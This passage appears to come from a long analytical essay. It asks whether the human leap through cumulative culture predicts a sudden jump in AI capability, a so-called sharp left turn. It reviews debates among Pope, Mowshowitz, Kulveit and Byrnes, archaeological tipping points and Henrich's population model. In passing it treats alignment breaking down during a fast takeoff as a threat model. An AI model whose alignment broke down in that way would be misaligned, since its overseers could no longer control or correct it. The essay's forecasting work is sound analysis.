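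*Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding 2020) calls the gap between humans and chimpanzees a "zero-to-one difference" and argues that such a change cannot happen again. A species can begin to accumulate knowledge only once, and an AI that accumulates it somewhat faster than we do would be joining a process already under way. This is plausible for an AI slightly better than a human researcher. But the change from zero to one mattered because the new process was so much faster than what came before, and a later process could be much faster again. Vinding's argument therefore counts against a repeat of the same jump, but doesn't settle whether a different one could occur.

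Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains the human jump by the same change. In most animals, what the brain learns over a lifetime is lost at death, and natural selection then slightly changes the mix of genes in the species. By his count, the brain takes a billion small learning steps for every step of evolution. Humans pass on some of what they learn, and from this he estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

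That estimate treats one brain update as worth one generation of natural selection. Pope thinks the brain probably gets more out of each step, which would make his figure conservative. But brains spend much of their learning on walking, recognising faces and other skills that every earlier brain also learned. If the average update were worth a hundred-thousandth of a generation of selection, the advantage would vanish. Nobody has measured the share of their learning that people pass on. Pope assumed one part in 10,000, and at one part in a million the advantage would be only about 1,200.

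Pope's main argument requires only that the gap be large. Brains were already learning quickly, but nearly all of what they learned was lost. Once culture preserved some of it, progress sped up enormously without any sudden improvement in the brain. He argues that AI developers can't get a similar jump this way, because they don't devote most of their computing power to learning that they then throw away.

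The closest equivalent to human evolution in AI would be to train millions of small models with slightly different designs, delete each one and keep only a slightly better design. Developers instead put most of their computing power into one large training run. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computing to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final run. OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing. Giving the inner learning process far more resources also hasn't worked especially well. One method for teaching models to learn quickly used 10 to 40 times more computing in its inner loop than in its outer loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop.

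Developers discard old models when they train new ones, but Pope thinks little is lost, because each leading model takes far more computing to train than the one before. If each takes ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together took only about 11 percent as much as the latest, so recovering all of that computing would barely change the pace of progress.

Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff. AI systems could speed up AI research or deliberately gather data to learn new abilities, for instance by running biological experiments much faster than human scientists do. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the rise of humans.

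Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, thinks these two routes closely resemble human culture. AI systems that improve AI training are like people working out how to teach people, and AI systems that seek out data are like parents preparing lessons. He asks why many copies of a human-level AI researcher, each working at computer speed, would not accelerate progress by orders of magnitude. They might. In Davidson's example, if computing for experiments never runs short, a million copies make progress about 140 times faster at λ = 0.5, which is still far below 100,000-fold.

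Pope replied to Mowshowitz that a fast takeoff alone is not a sharp left turn, which also requires alignment to break down. This distinction explains part of their disagreement, because Mowshowitz would consider a move to vast superintelligence within a few years sharp enough whatever happens to alignment. Pope's argument about evolution does not show that such a move won't happen.

### Did culture remove a bottleneck?

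The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected in October 2023 that Pope has the biology wrong. Animals have many ways to pass things on besides genes. Their young copy them, mothers transmit hormones and microbes, and beavers leave dams behind. Monkeys also have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it. These make up about a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain, and Kulveit thinks they give the young a high-capacity channel for copying their parents. If animals had such channels all along, it is surprising that none evolved to gain so large a benefit from them before humans did.

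Mirror neurons are weaker evidence than Kulveit suggests, because a cell's response to an action doesn't show how much the animal learns from watching it. One could also object that none of these channels can carry much general knowledge about the world without symbolic language. Kulveit answered that this supports his case, because animals without language were missing a particular innovation and not just a wider channel, and an innovation can appear suddenly. He imagines a species whose members gain a 50 percent fitness advantage by exactly repeating a certain 128-bit spell. The species might have been able to transmit far longer messages for ages before any member found the spell.

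Kulveit suggests that culture began a second evolutionary search, which runs on brains and continues after any one brain dies. An idea spreads if each person who holds it passes it to more than one other person on average. Suppose 1,000 people hold an idea, and the holders in each round pass it to an average of 0.95 new people each. After 100 rounds, about 6 people hold it. If the average is 1.05, about 131,000 do. A small improvement in memory, trust or language could raise a species' average above one, and the search could then find things like fire, trade and better ways to communicate. As in Ngo's calculation about copying errors, a gradual change in the animal would lead to an abrupt change in what culture can do.

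The timing of the human rise is hard to explain with a single cause. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, began farming about 12,000 years ago and began writing about 6,000 years ago. Human brains have changed little over the last 100,000 years. Even if our species could accumulate knowledge from the start, it spent 96 percent of its history without agriculture. That doesn't refute Pope, because compounding growth looks flat for a long time. But something else, perhaps the number of people, must have helped determine when progress became fast. The change to farming societies was also a large jump, and it happened among people who already had language and culture.

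Pope concludes that we should not use evolution to forecast the rate of AI progress if we understand the mechanism behind the human jump and AI development lacks it. Kulveit denies that we understand the mechanism. If he is right, the absence of evolution's bottleneck in AI does not rule out a jump, because the bottleneck may not have caused the human one. His objection equally weakens the argument that the human case proves a jump is coming.

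### Has AI found an unused reserve since 2023?

Pope made his claim about unused reserves before three practices became central to AI development: reinforcement learning on reasoning, using more computation per question, and training on model outputs. Each releases ability that earlier methods left unused, so together they are a fair test of the claim.

In reinforcement learning on reasoning, a model works through a problem by writing out many steps, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Byrnes thinks OpenAI probably trained o1, an early system of this kind, on problems with known answers. The system then did better on new problems in science and mathematics, although Byrnes had heard that such models became slightly worse at poetry and similar tasks.

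A commenter on Pope's essay asked whether such training meets his conditions for a human-style jump, since each long chain of reasoning is like a short lifetime inside a larger process. One reply was that the analogy fails in an important way, because natural selection cannot write what an animal learned into its offspring's genes. Training, however, can adjust the model according to the contents of its reasoning, and the model does not start from scratch on the next problem.

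Ability can still rise abruptly when developers scale up a neglected stage of training. Suppose that reinforcement learning takes up 1 percent of the computing power used to train a model. A developer can increase it a hundredfold and only about double the total, but a second hundredfold increase would multiply the new total by about 50. In this example, developers can scale up the neglected stage by a factor of about a hundred before the total rises steeply, whereas Pope was writing about a factor of a billion.

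More computation for each question could be a larger reserve, since a customer who badly wants an answer can pay for a thousand attempts. But the extra computation alone improves the answer without changing the model. Kulveit pointed out in 2023 that anything new you explained to GPT-4 was gone when you opened a new conversation. This weakens Pope's claim that AI has nothing like evolution's waste, because what a model works out in a conversation is lost, much as an animal's knowledge is lost when it dies without teaching its young.

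Training on model outputs can recover some of that loss. A model makes many attempts, a person or program picks out the good ones, and developers train the next model on them. The next model can then quickly produce answers that first took hours of computation. Pope recognised that this process resembles human culture more closely than automated research does, and considered it riskier. He expected it to run into limits unless AI systems also gathered new data, because people can learn only so much from theory without experiments.

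Byrnes calls it nonsense to treat new data as the main bottleneck, because scientists differ greatly in how much lasting progress they get out of each measurement, and the answer to a question may already be in badly analysed papers. He thinks culture needs people to generate and transmit ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on those, and that Pope describes only one of these three things. Language models were already good at transmission, but Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that publicly available models did not yet select ideas in a way that let the ideas accumulate to any significant degree.

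Selection is easier in chess or formal proof, where the rules determine whether an attempt succeeded, than in economics or military strategy. Humans built up mathematics without proof-checking software because they could judge whether an idea made sense, and that judgement improved with practice. Byrnes expects a future AI to have all three abilities in every field, which would take it far beyond human knowledge. He would bet that the transition will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

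On the evidence so far, Pope was roughly right about the size of the effect. METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 and about every four months from 2024. Even if the new practices caused the whole acceleration, they made progress less than twice as fast, which is far less than the effect he ascribes to culture. But an acceleration of that size still matters a great deal for forecasts. The figure is also an average over a short period, and a larger acceleration could come later, as it did for humans, whose progress would have looked unremarkable 200,000 years ago.

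Smooth progress so far is also limited evidence. A commenter on *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* was optimistic because capabilities had scaled fairly predictably. Byrnes paraphrased this, uncharitably by his own account, as the view that there will never be a sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet. His argument from human history is stronger. People went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with nearly the same brains, so we might not be able to predict from trends in the size or design of AI models what will happen once they can learn without limit on their own.

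### How much can one case show?

Mowshowitz's most general objection to Pope is that the human jump must make a jump in AI more likely, because we would consider one less likely than we do now if civilisation had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years. Pope replied that such a world is close to impossible. Given how natural selection and culture work, he thinks humans would have jumped whether or not learning systems generally tend to, so the human jump is no evidence either way about that tendency.

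Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much depends on whether humans would have jumped anyway. Suppose we start with a 20 percent probability that learning systems in general tend to jump, and that such a tendency would guarantee a human jump. If humans would almost certainly not have jumped without it, their jump raises the probability to nearly 100 percent. If they would have jumped anyway, as Pope believes, the probability stays at 20 percent.

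Most people's estimates should fall somewhere in between. Suppose someone is 70 percent confident in Pope's explanation and thinks that, if it is wrong, humans had only a 10 percent chance of jumping without G. The chance of a human jump without G is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 73 percent, and the probability of G rises from 20 percent to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.73), or about 26 percent. If Kulveit's objection lowers that person's confidence in Pope's explanation to 30 percent, the probability of G rises to about 40 percent instead. These inputs are illustrative, but they show that Mowshowitz is right to count the human case as evidence, though it is weak evidence for anyone who finds Pope's explanation likely.

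More research on human origins could narrow the range, but probably not by much. Biologists often test explanations of a trait by comparing species in which it evolved separately. Stout and Hecht (2017) find it puzzling that so few species have cumulative culture, given its benefits, and point out that comparative methods are ill suited to unique events. They turn instead to experiments, child development, archaeology and the brain systems that primates share for coordinating hand and eye. This work may eventually explain how humans came to accumulate culture, but an explanation of one case could not show how often other kinds of mind would do the same.

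The rise of humans is better evidence that a jump in AI progress is possible than that one will happen. It shows that a learning system can become far more capable while its basic design hardly changes, so forecasters should not assume that AI progress will always follow the size of training runs. But it can't be used to predict when a jump would come or how fast it would be, because there is no agreed way to convert evolutionary time into AI time. For example, the 12,000 years since farming began are about 600 human generations. If a generation corresponds to one AI model, and a new model appears every six months, the equivalent change would take 300 years, but if it corresponds to a single update during training, the change could take less than a day.

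The proposed causes of the human jump are more useful to forecasters than its speed. Pope, Berglund and Kulveit disagree about what happened, but all three emphasise a change in how knowledge accumulated. Such a change would be visible in AI development. For example, developers might find a cheap and reliable way for a model to keep what it learns from each task. That would be a reason to expect faster progress even if benchmark trends had not yet changed.

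## What happened when information moved outside human heads?

We can't tell from the human jump alone what usually happens when the way knowledge accumulates changes. The obvious candidates for further cases are Bentley and O'Brien's three tipping points. Bentley and O'Brien define these by where people kept information and what could work on it, and they treat other great changes, including farming and industry, as consequences of the tipping points.

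Language came first. It let people keep information in one another's heads, so a person no longer had to know everything, only whom to ask. People later began to store information outside the brain. Bentley and O'Brien trace this from the cave art and ornaments of the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age, through writing and mass media to the internet. Writing began in Mesopotamia in the fourth millennium BC, mainly as bookkeeping. For a long time only priests and scribes used it, and much later a few people used it to address many.

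The most recent change is technology that accumulates and manipulates vast amounts of information outside humans. Unlike a clay tablet or a book, which somebody has to read, a computer can search a library and combine what it finds. Bentley and O'Brien argue that people therefore no longer limit the growth of knowledge, which seems to perpetuate itself. In 2012, they pointed out that nobody could read more than a fraction of the available research. They thought only computers that could test hypotheses as well as search for information would relieve the overload.

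These may not be three separate cases. In their conclusion, Bentley and O'Brien call the ability to tap information outside one's own brain perhaps the most significant of the three, and they count both other people's heads and cave walls as places to keep it, which combines language with storage. The two differ mainly in durability, since a tablet can outlive everyone who knew what it recorded. A forecaster who wants a reference class therefore has one or two past cases, plus another that may still be under way.

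### What counts as a tipping point

Bentley and O'Brien use "tipping point" in a strict sense taken from climate science, in which a tiny perturbation must change the system qualitatively and irreversibly. Many writers use the term more loosely, for any milestone or sudden upturn. Exponential growth alone doesn't qualify under the strict definition, however fast it is, because it accelerates smoothly. The effects of crossing a threshold can also arrive long after the perturbation, and they may not show up as a break on a graph.

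The archaeologist Colin Renfrew modelled hunter-gatherers living near farmers. In his model, as the climate or another outside condition slowly changes, foraging remains the better choice for generations, until a little more change makes farming better and the group has to switch abruptly. Going back can be impossible once the population has grown, because foraging could not feed many times the about six million people who lived on Earth just before agriculture.

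Language clearly changed human life qualitatively. Speakers can place one thought inside another without limit, so a finite vocabulary can produce endless messages. A threshold is harder to find. Bentley and O'Brien themselves describe speech as a point in a long process that gradually put older features of the jaw, tongue and larynx to new use. They cite evidence that complex communication was possible by about 600,000 years ago and estimates that language originated between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago.

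Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, reach similar dates by a different method. They listed 103 cultural traits, from the stone hammer to the eyed needle, and identified the simplest kind of observation or teaching that would have been enough to pass each one on. Specialists in the crafts then helped them correct these assessments. The results suggest that people could explain things effectively, perhaps with gestures and words together, at least 600,000 years ago, and that modern language emerged between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. This evidence is indirect, because people may have talked fluently long before they made anything that was hard to teach. The 100,000-year range is also too wide to show whether a small event started the change.

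There is a good argument that language became irreversible. *The origins of human cumulative culture* proposes that the stock of skills eventually grew too large for any one person to master much of it, which would have left specialists permanently dependent on one another. Such a group could not survive without communicating.

Storage outside the brain meets the irreversibility criterion less well. Greek palace scribes used a script called Linear B until the palaces fell around 1200 BC, and Greeks then went without writing for some four centuries. Societies have lost other skills when their populations shrank. Humanity has never lost writing, so the claim of irreversibility is safer for the species than for any one society. Farming arguably meets the strict definition better than cave art does, although Bentley and O'Brien treat farming as derivative.

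The definition also makes the claim hard to refute, because almost any archaeological record would be compatible with a tipping point if the perturbation can be tiny, the effects can be delayed and the curve can look smooth. The useful part of the account for a forecaster is its description of how the process changed.

### From parents to peers

Bentley and O'Brien distinguish the tempo of cultural change (its rate) from its mode (the kind of process that produces it). The terms come from palaeontology, where researchers debated whether species change gradually or mostly in short bursts when one lineage splits in two. A change in tempo can be a sign that the mode has changed.

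Bentley and O'Brien's main example is how skills are passed on. For millennia, craftspeople taught their children or apprentices, so technical knowledge passed down the generations. Bentley and O'Brien argue that this vertical transmission is now far too slow, and that most competitive technical knowledge has to move horizontally, between people of the same generation. They think a faster tempo forced this change in the mode of transmission.

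A technique can spread much faster between colleagues than from parent to child. If each parent teaches one child and a generation lasts 25 years, a new technique is passed on only four times in a century. If everyone who knows it instead teaches one new colleague a year, 1,024 people know it after ten years.

A move to horizontal transmission, in which practices pass between peers, changes what selection favours as well as how quickly selection works. A practice that passes only from parent to child disappears if it leaves families without surviving children. One that passes between peers can spread even if it leads people to have fewer children, because its fitness depends on how many learners it reaches.

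Peer-to-peer learning is older than Bentley and O'Brien's account might suggest. Colagè and d'Errico cite research showing that children in many societies learn a good deal by imitating other children, without formal lessons. But more of a society's difficult knowledge probably now passes between peers, and over greater distances.

### Was there an Upper Palaeolithic revolution?

*Expanding the causal menu* recounts that most archaeologists long thought modern behaviour had appeared suddenly in Europe around 50,000 years ago. Richard Klein also thinks it appeared suddenly, but in Africa, because a genetic mutation changed the brain 50,000 to 40,000 years ago. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that it accumulated gradually in Africa, starting by 200,000 to 150,000 years ago. *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort* reviews more recent work that complicates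 both accounts. Manuel Will and colleagues found that behaviour changed differently in different parts of Africa and did not advance steadily in any of them, and Nicholas Conard proposes several independent origins.

The African finds are hard to reconcile with a sudden start. By about 100,000 years ago people were mixing ochre into pigments and piercing shells to wear, according to *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language*, and by about 80,000 years ago they were engraving geometric patterns at Blombos Cave in South Africa. *Organization of residential space, site function variability, and seasonality of activities* points out that Neanderthals in Eurasia were burying their dead and wearing the talons of large birds of prey at broadly the same time as the early African innovations. A mutation in our own species 50,000 years ago can't explain either set of finds. *On the antiquity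 of language* calls the "modern human revolution" a myth that archaeologists have rejected.

Colagè and d'Errico's list of 103 traits allows a rough check. The table below sorts the traits by when each became established. It also gives separate figures for the two categories closest to storage outside the brain, which are representations (such as engravings and paintings) and memory systems (such as tally marks and number symbols).

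| First established | All traits | Representations and memory systems |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200,000 years ago | 40 | 0 |
| 200,000 to 100,000 years ago | 11 | 1 |
| 100,000 to 50,000 years ago | 25 | 3 |
| Last 50,000 years | 27 | 13 |

New traits of all kinds appeared more than four times as fast after 100,000 years ago as in the 100,000 years before. The rate hardly increased again 50,000 years ago, when the revolution is supposed to have happened. But 13 of the 17 ways of recording and depicting things date from the last 50,000 years. The counts depend on how the researchers divided up the traits (they list painting in one colour and painting in several separately), so small differences mean little, though the contrast between the two columns is large.

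Older ornaments and paintings have had longer to decay, which alone could make symbolic objects appear to surge late. Colagè and d'Errico cite a test by Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, who concluded that the rise in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago was real. They also cite Stibbard-Hawkes, who warns that some present-day foragers leave almost no lasting symbols, though they are as capable as anyone else. A real increase in symbols therefore need not mean that minds had changed. Bentley and O'Brien attribute the surge to larger and better-connected populations rather than to a change in minds.

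The evidence supports a weaker version of their argument about storage outside the brain. Human inventiveness did not begin in Ice Age Europe, but people there and elsewhere started putting much more information into durable objects at about that time. This happened tens of thousands of years after the first engravings, so the date a medium is invented is a poor guide to when its effects will arrive.

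### Thresholds in past societies

Written history offers more cases than prehistory. In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (2020), Shin, Price and colleagues examined whether societies grew first in size or in their capacity to handle information. They used Seshat, a databank that codes the features of past societies century by century. Their sample covered 285 polities, from villages to empires, in 30 regions, and ran from the Neolithic to just before each region industrialised.

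The Seshat team condensed 51 variables into nine scores. Four measure scale: population, territory, the population of the capital, and the number of levels in the hierarchy. The others cover government, infrastructure, writing, texts and money. The team then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between cases. That sum accounted for 77 percent of the variation and nearly always rose over time, so the team concluded that societies develop along a single dimension of complexity.

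Shin and colleagues also examined the next weighted sum, which accounts for only 6 percent of the variation. It gives positive weight to writing, money and texts and negative weight to territory and population, so it rises when a society's record-keeping grows faster than its size and falls when its size grows faster. Its average falls, then rises, then falls again as overall complexity increases.

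Shin and colleagues interpret this as three stages. Societies first grow mainly in size, until they reach a "Scale Threshold". Record-keeping and exchange then improve faster than size grows, up to an "Information Threshold", after which size again grows fastest. Upper Egypt was near the Scale Threshold around 3600 BC. Japan's Kansai region was close to the Information Threshold in AD 400 and past it by 500. By 600, the region had a national treasury, a script and a law code, and the dominant clan had greatly extended its territory.

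In this account, societies develop better information systems in response to problems of size, and those systems then allow further growth. A new way of storing information therefore doesn't start the process. The account also implies that removing one bottleneck exposes another. Shin and colleagues speculate that some unexplained collapses happened because a society had outgrown its ability to process information, though they say the databank is too small to test this.

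The evidence is suggestive at best. The authors identified the turning points by inspecting graphs, and most of the American societies in the sample never reach the Scale Threshold. The Incas of Cuzco are the only American society in the sample that clearly passes both thresholds, and the only one whose recording system, the knotted cords known as quipu, went beyond simple memory aids. The authors suspect that American societies stayed small because they lacked animals able to carry riders or heavy loads. But the sample leaves out the Maya, who had writing, as well as Teotihuacan and the Aztecs.

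A ceiling in the scores could also create the final stage. Once a society has coins and a full written literature, it can hardly score any higher on money or texts, so further growth can only show up as increased size. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that this might explain why advanced societies look so alike in the data.

They are similarly cautious about a division of societies into two clusters, one simple and one complex, which they think partly results from when researchers began recording each region. Miranda and Freeman find much the same division in *The two types of society*, but treat it as a real feature of how societies organise themselves.

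Many early societies also have missing data, such as their population or tax system. The Seshat team filled the gaps by multiple imputation, which replaces each missing value with several plausible ones and carries the uncertainty through the analysis. This is better than treating a lack of evidence as evidence of absence. Critics led by Bret Beheim showed that another Seshat study, on when societies began to believe in moralising gods, depended on that mistake, and its authors retracted it in 2021. The threshold findings do not directly share the flaw. But if the plausible values come from patterns in better-documented societies, imputation will tend to make poorly documented societies resemble them. Poorly documented societies are most common at the early end, where the Scale Threshold lies.

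### Is culture replacing genes?

In *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (2021), Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argue that, over a still longer timescale, culture is gradually replacing genes as the main way humans inherit what they need to survive. Waring and Wood expect selection to act more and more on groups and less on individuals, because groups hold much of this culture in common.

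Their main mechanism is cultural pre-emption, in which culture solves a problem before natural selection can. Caesarean sections, for example, save mothers and babies who would otherwise have died. This weakens selection against the traits that make birth dangerous and slightly raises the chance that a daughter born this way will need the operation herself, so the population comes to depend a little more on hospitals.

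Waring and Wood also review cases in which genes and culture influenced each other. Dairy farming spread together with a gene that lets adults digest milk, and models suggest that the human brain tripled in size because a larger brain could hold more useful culture. The best evidence that genes influenced culture is that stone tools barely changed for nearly two million years, perhaps because early humans weren't yet able to learn anything more complicated. This constraint later ended, and Waring and Wood find few signs of a similar one today.

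In a preprint, *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, they explain culture's advantage with the breeder's equation, which plant and animal breeders use to predict how much a trait will change. Per unit of time, the change is

ΔZ = h²S / G

where h² is heritability (how faithfully differences are passed on), S is how strongly selection favours some variants, and G is the length of a generation. For culture, a generation is the time between learning something and passing it on. Suppose selection is equally strong in both systems. With a heritability of 0.3 and a generation of 25 years, genes deliver 0.012 units of change a year. Culture with a heritability of only 0.1 and a one-year generation delivers 0.1 units, about eight times as much. Less faithful copying can therefore still produce faster change.

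This supports the claim that culture can adapt faster, but not necessarily that a transition is under way. Waring and Wood propose measuring the transition with an index that divides the share of the differences between people that culture explains by the share that culture and genes explain together. If culture explains 30 percent of the differences in some trait and genes explain 20 percent, the index is 0.6. A rising index would support the theory, but they don't report its value over time.

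The index could fall as culture becomes more important. If everyone who needs glasses has them, culture no longer explains any of the differences in how well people see, although nearly everyone with poor eyesight depends on culture to see well. Comparing differences between people therefore can't measure how much adaptive information a population stores in culture.

Waring and Wood restated their view in the journal BioScience in September 2025. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* quotes Waring saying our species is "in the middle of a great evolutionary transition". Wood said, "Cultural evolution eats genetic evolution for breakfast." They call the theory testable and plan to begin collecting long-term data, which suggests that the direct evidence is still to come.

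Other researchers are more cautious. Kasser, Lala and colleagues (2025), in *Not by Selection Alone*, observe that many people think the evidence that genes and culture evolve together is limited to a few examples, such as milk digestion, though they think a broader approach would reveal more. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, introduce a collection of papers on whether human societies are becoming a new kind of individual. They call the field largely speculative. In the collection's last paper, Daniel McShea argues that no such transition has happened or is likely soon.

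Even if Waring and Wood are right, information can move from genes to culture without leaving human heads. A midwife's skill, for example, is cultural but stored in her brain. Waring and Wood's theory gives forecasters another example of a faster system of inheritance taking over from a slower one, but they can't use it to estimate how quickly machines could take over from people. The takeover the theory describes has been going on for perhaps two million years and is not complete.

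### Are humans still the bottleneck?

Bentley and O'Brien wrote that machines that manipulate information had already appeared. Computers have processed information outside human heads for decades, but the other part of their description, that people stop being the bottleneck, need not follow. That happens only if knowledge can keep growing faster without more human work.

Bentley and O'Brien reported a disagreement about how far machines could go in science. The physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams argued that machines might work out the consequences of accepted theories but had no way to overturn them. Ross King, who builds robot scientists, and his colleagues replied that scientific ability is a continuum, like skill at chess, and that machines could improve gradually until they reached the level of a Newton or a Darwin.

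In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic calls this measure the R&D Automation Index. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind it. People still supervised the work that Claude led. If the 26 percent were a share of working time and Claude's part became instantaneous, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, because the remaining human work would take as long as before.

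OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. This figure leaves out any tasks on which the agents failed even with help.

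Research from outside the AI companies suggests that the bottleneck has moved. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). At the upper end, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Downloads did not rise to match. Writing code has become much easier, but someone still has to decide what to build and finish it, and users have limited attention. This resembles the pattern Shin and colleagues see in early states, where one capacity grows until another holds it back.

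People have probably become less of a bottleneck in mathematics than in any other field, because software can check proofs. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A specialist who spent a week on each manuscript would need almost 14 years to check them all. Lean removes much of that work, but mathematicians still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and decide which results are worth building on.

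## What do models of cumulative culture say about the speed of progress?

The way people store knowledge has changed too few times for us to tell from history how much faster knowledge grows when more minds work on it, or when they copy one another more accurately. Since the early 2000s, anthropologists and biologists have studied these effects with small mathematical models. Depending on their assumptions, these models can produce steady growth, exponential growth, a plateau or a series of bursts, so a forecaster has to ask which assumptions fit AI research.

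### The best of N learners

A lot of later work builds on the model in Henrich (2004), *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In the model, N people each have some level of a skill, such as making fishing nets, and everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best net-maker. Most end up worse than the expert because they misread what the expert does or forget part of it, but a few end up better through luck or experiment.

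Henrich describes the learners' results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Its peak is below the expert's skill by α (alpha), the typical copying loss. The second parameter, β, measures how widely the results spread. It is unrelated to the β in the takeoff growth equation, which describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

The change in average skill from one generation to the next has two parts. One is the gap between the best person and the average person, since every learner starts from the best. If the curve for the current generation peaks at a, the probability that one person's skill lies below x is exp(−e^(−(x−a)/β)). The probability that all N people lie below x is that expression raised to the power N, which turns out to be the same curve moved up by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. So the best of N people is on average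 β ln N above the mean. The other part is the average result of copying. The mean of a Gumbel distribution lies 0.577β above its peak, so the average learner ends up 0.577β − α away from the expert. Adding the two parts gives the change in average skill:

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

In every generation, imperfect copying lowers skill, and choosing skilled people to copy raises it. Mistakes help as long as people make different ones, because some mistakes happen to improve the skill and the next generation can copy the people who made them.

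Skill grows only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is eight times β, the threshold is about 1,670 people. With 1,000 people, average skill falls by about 0.5β per generation, and with 10,000 it rises by 1.8β. Going from 10,000 people to 1,000,000 adds 4.6β per generation, which more than triples the pace. Another hundredfold increase adds the same 4.6β but raises the pace by only about 70 percent. The threshold depends heavily on how hard the skill is to copy. It is about 80 people if α is five times β, and about 34,000 if α is eleven times β.

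People also learn a good deal from their parents, who are rarely the most skilled. If learners copy the expert only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole right-hand side is multiplied by p and the threshold doesn't change. In this model, the move from parents to peers that Bentley and O'Brien describe would have made progress faster but would not have determined whether it occurred.

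*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* points out that this model makes the strong assumption that learners can always identify the most skilled person, without being distracted by prestige or conformity. Real learners choose among the people they know. Someone who can compare 150 acquaintances benefits from the best of those 150, however large the population is, at least until good techniques have had time to spread. N should therefore count the people who can learn from one another.

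### Tasmania and other evidence

Henrich built the model to explain a loss of technology. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Some of the difference came from forgetting. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old, but only one for every fifteen in layers 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago.

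Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He leaves out children and the elderly and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which gives an N of 800 to 1,000. If isolation reduced the pool of learners from 4,000 to 1,000, a skill with α at eight times β would go from improving by 0.9β per generation to declining by 0.5β. An easier skill, with α at five times β, would keep improving. This fits the record fairly well, because Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer over the same period.

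The fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody has measured α or β for any of these tools. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would estimate them by experiment. Until they do, one can always pick a ratio of α to β that puts bone tools above the threshold before the flood and below it afterwards.

His case against rival explanations is stronger. Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed, for instance because grease and ochre kept out the cold better than clothes. If so, other foragers on cold coasts should have made similar choices. But the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived ten degrees further south, sewed capes and leggings and hunted with nets, barbed spears and bows. A small population might also have lost skills by chance, but then it should have lost simple tools as well as complex ones, and somebody should have reinvented the useful ones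 in 3,500 years. The evidence from fish bones is still disputed. They vanish from the Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, which may mean that people stopped fishing, or that the older bones came from the stomachs of seals.

The comparison with Tierra del Fuego also suggests that contact mattered more than population size. Tierra del Fuego had at least twice as many people as Tasmania, but doubling the population adds only 0.7β to the equation. The Fuegians also exchanged techniques with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging peoples, they and the Tasmanians tied for the simplest food-getting tools.

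In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended this kind of explanation to the Upper Palaeolithic, and Bentley and O'Brien rely on their work when they argue that the pace of cultural change usually depends on population size. Other researchers doubt both applications, because the models link population to complexity only under conditions they consider implausible, and because they often find no such link in the archaeological and ethnographic records. Defenders can answer that counting the people in one band is a poor test, since N includes everyone they learn from. That answer is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because archaeologists can estimate the size of an ancient group more easily than its contacts.

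Better evidence comes from more recent times. Henrich and Muthukrishna report a study by Winkler and colleagues, who matched American patents to census data from 1880 to 1940. More populous counties produced more patents per person, and the effect was larger in counties with more varied surnames, which Winkler's team used as a rough measure of how differently people thought. People with the same surname patented more when they lived in a more diverse county. Inventive people may have moved to such places, so the team also used immigration that depended on accidents such as famines abroad and the route of a railway.

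In laboratory studies, volunteers modify an object such as a paper aeroplane or a basket and pass it on to the next participant. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, improvements are more likely to accumulate when participants can teach or talk, and in larger or partly connected groups. Improvements can accumulate even if nobody understands why the design works. These studies support the direction of the models' predictions, but laboratory groups are much smaller than scientific communities, so the results can't show what happens as N grows from thousands to millions.

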